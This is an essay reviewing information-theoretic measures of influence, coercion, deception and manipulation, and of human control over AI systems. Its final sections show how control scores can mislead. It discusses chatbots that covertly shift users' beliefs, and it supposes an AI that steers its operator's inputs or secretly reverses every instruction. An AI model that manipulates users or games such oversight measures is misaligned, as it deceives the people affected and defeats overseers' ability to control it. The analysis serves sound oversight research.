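Selmonaj and colleagues state that the change in certainty equals the mutual information between A's move and B's. This can't be right in general, because mutual information is never negative and their results include negative changes. The judge is certain to acquit before the report and certain of her verdict after it, so her certainty doesn't change, although the report has 0.97 bits of influence. Unlike mutual information, the change in certainty compares B's certainty with what it was before A acted.

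More importantly, Selmonaj and colleagues tested whether the score tracks benefit by comparing it with changes in each agent's value function in three games. In a foraging game, where all the agents had to surround the same apple and load it together, certainty usually rose along with value. For example, an agent that took its place below the apple made it clearer to the others where to stand.

In Tag, where predators chase prey, approaching predators made the prey more certain of what to do, probably because fleeing was the only sensible choice. Their effect on the prey's value was low. In simulated football, teammates made one striker more certain of what to do just before he scored, but over 50 matches neither teammates nor opponents had a noticeable average effect on the certainty or value of the player with the ball.

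Selmonaj and colleagues conclude that certainty may signal both positive and negative contributions. We would expect this from the three sources at the roadside, since a policy shows what B will do but not how B will fare. The scores are still useful to someone who knows the game well enough to interpret them, but that person is using knowledge of the game, in place of payoffs, to judge whether a contribution is positive or negative.

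The method also requires every agent's exact action probabilities, including in the artificial states between moves, and it assumes that every agent sees the whole state. The word "intended" in its name refers to the effect A's move would have had on agents that have yet to move. The method doesn't test whether A planned that effect.

### Threats and remaining options

Carroll and colleagues use the philosopher Allen Wood's definition of coercion, which is reducing someone's acceptable choices to a single option. Coercion leaves the victim's reasoning intact. If B obeys a threat, it is making the right decision in a situation that the threatener has made worse.

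Empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can bring about, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* obtains egoistic or altruistic behaviour by choosing whose empowerment an agent maximises. Empowerment detects physical restraint but can miss threats. B can still cross or stand still when threatened with a fine, so B's empowerment over its own position is 1 bit with the threatener, just as it is with the adviser. It would fall to zero if A locked B in. Empowerment also counts options that are of no use to B, which Selmonaj and colleagues illustrate with keys that open extra routes leading nowhere useful.

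To detect a threat, we have to count *acceptable* options, which requires B's payoffs and a threshold. Suppose B accepts any option with an expected payoff above −3 points. When B is alone, it has two acceptable options, because crossing blindly is worth −2 and stopping is worth 0. After the threatener signals "go", stopping loses B 10 points, so only crossing is acceptable. With a threshold of −1, B had only one acceptable option even before the signal, which was stopping.

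We also need a baseline to tell a threat from an offer. A could fine B 10 points for disobeying or pay it 10 points for obeying. Both make obedience 10 points better than disobedience, and B may respond to them identically. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes coercion as often involving a threat to make someone worse off than a baseline. One of its examples is ransomware, a program that locks people out of their own data until they pay. If the baseline is set after the data are locked, the payment looks like a fair purchase, because the victim is better off paying than not paying.

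The same work raises the concern that firms controlling essential online services could extract concessions on privacy by threatening to lock users out. If every user gives in, the firm never locks anyone out, so the analyst would need to know the firm's policy as well as its past actions, as with the teacher whose threat always works.

### False beliefs

The deceiver leaves B's payoffs and options alone and changes what B believes about them. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) models this with a listener that has a probability for each possible state of the world, s. After a message m, it updates these in proportion to how likely it thinks the speaker would be to send m in that state:

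new belief in s ∝ (assumed probability of m in s) × (old belief in s)

It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. When the listener has to be modelled, the simplest model is a naive listener that assumes whatever the speaker states is true with some fixed high probability.

If that probability is 0.9 at the roadside, "go" raises B's belief that the road is clear from 0.5 to 0.9. Crossing now seems worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points, so B plans to cross. We can check whether the message brought B closer to the truth by giving B's belief the same logarithmic penalty as a learned model's prediction. The penalty is 1 bit before the signal. The adviser's "go" lowers it to 0.15 bits, and the deceiver's raises it to 3.32 bits. Both signals move B's belief by the same amount, so we can tell them apart only by comparing that belief with the truth.

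That comparison has two limits. First, an honest adviser with a broken sensor could produce the same false beliefs as the deceiver. According to Carroll and colleagues, most definitions therefore require that the deceiver *intends* the listener to believe something the deceiver thinks is false. Second, a deceiver may not have to say anything untrue. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to stop you from boarding a plane by telling you about real crashes.

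The prosecutor also does nothing wrong by this measure, because the judge correctly believes that half of the defendants with a "guilty" report are guilty.

To measure a change in beliefs, we have to assume a model of how the listener updates if it is software, or ask before and after if it is a person. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) treats the shift in a user's beliefs as a measurable short-term effect of manipulation by a chatbot, following work by Shen and colleagues on chatbots with hidden incentives. But good advice also shifts beliefs, so a shift counts as evidence of manipulation only because the researchers know about the chatbot's hidden aim.

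### Intent and openness

Manipulation is the hardest of these terms to define. Carroll and colleagues identify four features that definitions draw on:

- An incentive exists if changing a person's behaviour or state of mind would increase the reward a system gets in training.
- Intent requires that we can understand the system as planning or reasoning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
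- Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm can mean a worse outcome for the person, or damage to their ability to decide for themselves.

Carroll and colleagues distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion by whether the influence is covert. Someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Manipulation works without the person's knowledge. By this test, the threatener coerces and the deceiver manipulates, since they count deception as a kind of manipulation. The prosecutor does neither, because the judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing.

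*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) contrasts open persuasion with the covert pursuit of an objective that the user hasn't consented to and has no reason to suspect. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) puts more weight on the method, and defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects to tying manipulation too closely to secrecy, because a guilt trip can work on someone who sees what is going on. It still accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, but one that sometimes fails.

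Each feature has its own measurement problem. We can look for an incentive by drawing a causal diagram of the training process and checking for a path from the system's action, through the person, to the system's reward. An agent trained on the social influence reward always has such a path, because it is rewarded for changing B's behaviour. A program that chooses maths exercises to improve a student's results has one too, and calling that manipulation would make the word useless. A path also doesn't show that the system has learned to exploit it.

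Covertness is hard to measure because asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. They may also misunderstand how the system works, as its designers sometimes do.

Definitions of intent usually refer to what the system expects its actions to do, which is hard to determine from a neural network. Carroll and colleagues mention a more practical approach, based on defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. At the roadside, we could make B do the opposite of each signal nine times in ten and let A relearn. The adviser would start signalling "stop" when the road was clear, so that B still crossed safely. The deceiver would also reverse its signals, and B would still walk in front of trucks. The influence reward alone would give A no incentive to change its signals, because its score in bits would stay the same.

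The test reveals which outcome A works to preserve, which no measure of influence in bits can do. But it requires controlling how B responds and watching A adapt, and outsiders can do neither with a commercial recommender system and its millions of users. Carroll and colleagues note that companies rarely give independent researchers access to such systems, and that evidence of manipulation would damage the company that published it.

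## Human control over an AI system measured as information from human inputs

When the source is a person and the target is an AI system, a measure of influence is also a candidate measure of control. The proposal is that a person controls a system to the extent that the person's inputs determine what it does. With A as the person and B as the system, we can write this as a share:

control = I(Aⁿ → Bⁿ) / H(Bⁿ)

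The person's share of control is the directed information from their inputs to the system's actions, divided by the entropy of those actions. If the system obeys "go" and "stop" signals nine times in ten and the person sends them equally often, the share is 53%. The other 47% could come from anything else that affects the system, such as what it observes or random choices in its software. In Abel and colleagues' terms, the directed information is the system's plasticity towards the person's inputs.

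The proposal gives a degree of control, where rules about AI often ask only whether there is a human in the loop.

### What the automation leaves undecided

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, start from the other side. They ask how much the automation decides, and credit the human with the rest. Let Z be the action finally taken, and let B now stand for everything the automation has observed, inferred and recommended:

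responsibility = H(Z | B) / H(Z)

They call this causal responsibility, meaning the human's unique contribution to the outcome rather than duties or legal liability. It is 0 if the automation's variables determine the action and 1 if the action is independent of them. The measure attributes all the remaining uncertainty about the action to the human, which is correct only if nothing else, such as a mechanical fault, affects the action.

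The main example is a weapon that classifies each object it detects as a target or not a target. An operator with a separate source of information then decides whether to fire. The operator makes the final decision, so the directed information from the operator's decisions to the weapon's actions is 100% of the entropy. Yet the operator's responsibility can be close to zero, because the decisions may add almost nothing to the automation's recommendations.

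How much human operators add depends mainly on whether they or the automation are better at telling targets from other objects. Douer and Meyer assume a rational operator who knows how reliable the automation is and shares its designers' priorities. If the automation is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's responsibility falls below 20%, and at more than three times it is close to zero. If they are equally sensitive, the operator's responsibility is 40–60% when both are good at the task and 60–80% when both are poor.

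The operator's responsibility rises if the operator and the designers disagree about which mistakes are worse, because the operator then has reason to distrust the automation's recommendations. When the automation is three times as sensitive as the operator, a large disagreement raises the operator's responsibility from under 10% to 40–50%.

Douer and Meyer conclude that a policy of keeping humans in the loop can be misleading. They also find that responsibility is the same whether the weapon waits for the operator's approval or fires unless the operator objects. But this result ignores time. If the operator looks away for a minute, a weapon that waits for approval won't fire during that minute, while one that fires by default still will.

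The formula measures an operator's independence from the automation, whether or not the operator uses that independence well. An operator who reverses every recommendation is assigned zero responsibility, because the automation still determines the action. An operator who ignores the automation and tosses a coin is assigned 100%.

### Computed, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer (2019) compared the formula with real behaviour in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. They asked 60 students to act as factory inspectors. Each item appeared as a rectangle, and defective items tended to be longer. A red or green light showed how an automated system had classified the item, and the student then accepted or rejected it. The researchers controlled the accuracy of both the students and the systems. They gave each student 50 practice items with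 each system and measured responsibility on the next 50.

In one example, a less accurate student works with an accurate system. The light is red for 42.5% of items. A student who combined both sources of information perfectly would reject 98.1% of items after a red light and 1.3% after a green one. The entropy of the student's decision is 0.983 bits, and knowing the light's color reduces it to 0.115 bits. The student's computed responsibility is therefore 0.115 / 0.983, or about 12%.

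In a second experiment, 30 less accurate students used the same accurate system and an overcautious version of it, which gave a red light for 65% of intact items. Students also rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Student | System | Computed | Measured | Felt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
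| Accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Less accurate | Accurate (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Less accurate | Overcautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

The correlation was 0.98 between computed and measured responsibility and 0.94 between measured and felt responsibility. Both correlations come from only six group averages. They show only that the values rise and fall together, and the values can still differ widely, as 46% and 12% do.

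That gap is the most interesting result for anyone who wants to use the formula to measure control. The less accurate students overestimated themselves and overrode the accurate system too often. Their decisions were worse than the system's classifications, so they would have done better to follow the light every time. They had more responsibility than the formula's recommended level, and this would have made the factory worse off.

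How responsible the students felt depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed. Asking operators whether they feel in control is therefore probably a poor substitute for measuring their control.

An inquiry into a single accident can't use entropies, because one event gives no frequencies. For such cases, Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, propose two other measures. One compares what a rational human would have believed with all the available information, with the system's information alone, and with the human's own information alone:

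share = D(all, system alone) / [D(all, system alone) + D(all, own alone)]

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of probabilities. If the human's own information changes nothing, the share is zero.

The other measure rates how reasonable the human's choice was. It divides e^(expected payoff of the choice) by e^(expected payoff of the best choice). Suppose an inspector sees a red light from the accurate system and a rectangle whose length is equally likely for defective and intact items. The chance of a defect is then 82%. Under the experiment's scoring, rejecting is worth 0.65 points on average and accepting is worth −1.47, so accepting scores e^(−2.12) = 0.12. If every payoff were doubled, accepting would score 0.014, although the mistake would be the same. An inquiry would therefore have to justify its payoff units before using the score against anyone.

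### Control a person could exercise

In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani (2017) focus on what a person could do, whereas all the measures above describe what people did or what a rational person would do. They want robots to have some of the properties behind Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, including obedience to humans, without the robots having to understand words such as "harm" or "order".

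Human-to-robot transfer empowerment, proposed as a counterpart to obedience, measures a person's potential influence on what a robot senses. Keeping it high gives the robot a reason to stay within hearing range of the person, but not to follow instructions. A measure of control should therefore capture how much the person's actions influence the robot's actions.

Salge and Polani also object to relying on a kill switch, because shutting a robot down can cause harm if it is doing something vital, and sometimes safety requires the robot to act. They don't claim that empowerment is a complete account of ethical behaviour.

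*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) has a related aim: a robot that increases a person's control over the world they share. It measures this control as effective empowerment, the mutual information between the person's actions and future states while the robot is present. Because this measures control over the world rather than the robot, a robot could score well by clearing obstacles out of the person's way while ignoring every command. Like other measures of realised influence, it is zero for someone who always does the same thing.

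### What a supervisor gains by watching

A supervisor who corrects a system needs to know what it is doing. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd (2000) put a limit on how much that knowledge can help. They measure control by how far it reduces the entropy of the system's state:

reduction with information ≤ largest reduction without information + I(X; C)

X is the system's state before the supervisor acts, and C is the supervisor's choice of action. Each bit of information about the system can remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty.

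Suppose a delivery robot is heading for one of eight numbered doors around a circular hall, all equally likely, so its destination has an entropy of 3 bits. Its supervisor can only shift the destination by some number of doors. If she doesn't know where the robot is heading, no shift reduces the uncertainty. If she learns whether the door's number is odd or even (1 bit), she can shift odd-numbered destinations by one door, which leaves four possible doors, or 2 bits. If she knows the exact door, she can send the robot to any door she likes.

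A command that works from any state doesn't require this information. "Return to base" determines the robot's final position wherever it was going, while "stop where you are" may not. A supervisor with commands like "return to base" can therefore have a lot of control over an AI system she knows little about, though she needs information to decide when to use them. The bound also doesn't account for which state is better, so a robot that reliably goes to the wrong door is under perfect control by this measure.

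Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, compares their work to the theory of memoryless channels and leaves learning and adaptive controllers for future work. Other research has found limits on how well feedback can suppress disturbances. According to *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020), the information-theoretic versions of these limits apply to any stabilising controller that doesn't use future information, including one trained by machine learning.

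### Ten bits a second

People can't supply information very quickly. In 2024 the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour has a throughput of about 10 bits per second. Fast typing gives a similar figure. Someone who types 120 words a minute enters about 10 characters a second, and each character of English carries about 1 bit, because it is fairly predictable from the preceding text.

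At about 5 bits per word, a 20-word instruction contains about 100 bits and takes 10 seconds to type. Suppose an AI agent works on it for eight hours and writes a million tokens (words or pieces of words), each with half a bit of entropy given everything before it, for a total of 500,000 bits. Directed information from the person can't exceed the entropy of the person's inputs, so the instruction can account for at most 0.02% of the run's entropy.

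If the person typed without a break for all eight hours, the limit would rise to 288,000 bits, or 58% of what one agent does. If the same typing were spread over 20 agents, it could determine at most 2.9% of what they do.

These percentages may understate human control, because most of the 500,000 bits may not matter to anyone. Suppose a person tells the agent to book a train to a particular city on a particular day. With 1,000 possible cities and seven days, all equally likely, the choice has an entropy of 12.8 bits. If the agent books the right train, the instruction has determined all 12.8 bits. The rest of the run consists of details such as how the agent worded its notes. It seems more sensible to measure control over outcomes the person cares about than over every token, although the person may not have thought of all those outcomes in advance.

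The calculation also leaves out human decisions made before the run. Developers may have trained the agent never to spend more than its budget, which is a strong form of control. But if the agent never overspends, this behavior doesn't vary, so the training counts for zero bits. To detect its effect, a researcher would have to compare agents trained differently.

With a language model, the researcher can at least calculate how much a particular instruction affected a particular run. The model gives a probability for every token, so she can replay the same text with a different instruction in front of it. The instruction's contribution is

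log₂ [probability of the run given this instruction / average probability over all instructions]

In practice, she has to replace "all instructions" with a sample. If the sample contains N equally weighted instructions, including the real one, the result can't exceed log₂ N. With a thousand instructions, she can therefore measure at most 10 bits, and measuring the full 100 bits would take about 10³⁰ instructions. Testing a few important decisions, such as which city the agent chooses, is more practical. The 2025 paper *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* measures influence in the opposite direction, from an agent's actions to what happens next.

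### Four hard cases

The proposal gives a poor answer in at least four kinds of case. The values here are in bits per decision:

| Case | Directed information | Capacity | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person presses a working stop button once in 10,000 rounds | 0.0015 | 1 | Capacity |
| The person picks fonts and colours, and the AI decides on loans | 16 | 16 | Weighting by importance |
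| The AI does the opposite of every instruction | 1 | 1 | Comparing outcomes with intentions |
| The AI suggests instructions, and the person accepts nine in ten | 0.469 | 1 | Comparison with people it hasn't advised |

A working stop button that people almost never press scores 0.0015 bits, barely more than the 0 bits a dead button would score. About 90% of records of 1,000 rounds contain no press at all, so they can't show whether the button works. Capacity clearly separates the two buttons, but measuring it requires testing what the system does when a person presses the button, preferably at moments the system can't predict.

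Even then, a capacity of 1 bit doesn't mean that the person is free to use the button. If a hospital depends on the system, stopping it may be too harmful to consider. As with the teacher's threat, the button can also be important despite its small capacity, if the system behaves well because it expects people to stop it if it doesn't.

A person can supply most of the information in an AI system's output by choosing only trivial settings. Suppose a bank employee chooses one of 256 fonts and one of 256 colours for each letter to a loan applicant, using every combination equally often. These choices carry 16 bits. The AI decides whether the applicant gets the loan, which carries 1 bit if it approves half of applicants. The employee then controls 16 of the 17 bits, or 94% of the letter's entropy, but has no influence on the decision. Measuring capacity instead doesn't fix this, because the employee's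 16 bits are already the maximum.

A weighting can correct this:

weighted control = Σ wₖ I(A; Bₖ) / Σ wₖ H(Bₖ)

Bₖ is one feature of what the system does, and wₖ is its importance. If each bit of the loan decision counts 1,000 times as much as a bit of formatting, the employee's share drops to 1.6%. This simple version works when the features are independent. Choosing the weights is the hard part because the bank and the applicant may disagree on them. Weighting also doesn't solve the stop button problem, because the button's score would still shrink as presses became rarer.

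**An AI that reacts, but not as intended.** An AI that does the opposite of every instruction gets a perfect score on this measure. As with Dahl's defiant son, the score is fair if the person knows about the reversal. If she doesn't, she gets the opposite of what she intended every time. Neither capacity nor weighting would change the score. Adding her intention as another variable doesn't help either, because the AI's action would share a full bit with her intention while always contradicting it. We have to check how often the outcome is the one she intended.

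In *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, Jiang, Croft and Burke (2024) rewarded an agent for responding to another party. Two players approached each other along a corridor, each with the goal of either meeting the other or getting past. The agent received an extra reward equal to the transfer entropy from the other player's past moves to its own current move. Adding this reward improved collaboration in simulations, in virtual games with people and in trials with physical robots. The extra reward alone would be equally high for an agent that always stepped towards the other player and one that always stepped away, but the agent's separate reward for its own goal gave it a reason to prefer one.

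Mutual information can overstate a person's control when the AI has shaped the person's input. Suppose an AI suggests "go" or "stop" at random, the person gives the suggested instruction nine times in ten, and the AI then obeys. The mutual information between instruction and action is 1 bit, the same as if the person were fully in control. Directed information counts the suggestion as one of the AI's earlier actions and attributes only the remaining 0.469 bits to the person. Douer and Meyer's formula gives the same value if the suggestion is counted as part of the automation.

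Capacity makes this case worse because, as Salge and Polani explain, the calculation disconnects a person's actions from whatever she has sensed. It therefore assigns her the full 1 bit even if she always types what the AI tells her to. That figure correctly describes what she could do, but it doesn't show whether she ever would.

Directed information also fails to detect the AI's influence if the AI always recommends approval and the person always approves, or if the AI changed what the person wants before the record began, which is the kind of power Lukes described. Detecting such influence, whether or not it is manipulation, requires comparing the person with people the AI hasn't advised or has advised differently. These comparisons will be harder to make as more people use the same few systems every day.
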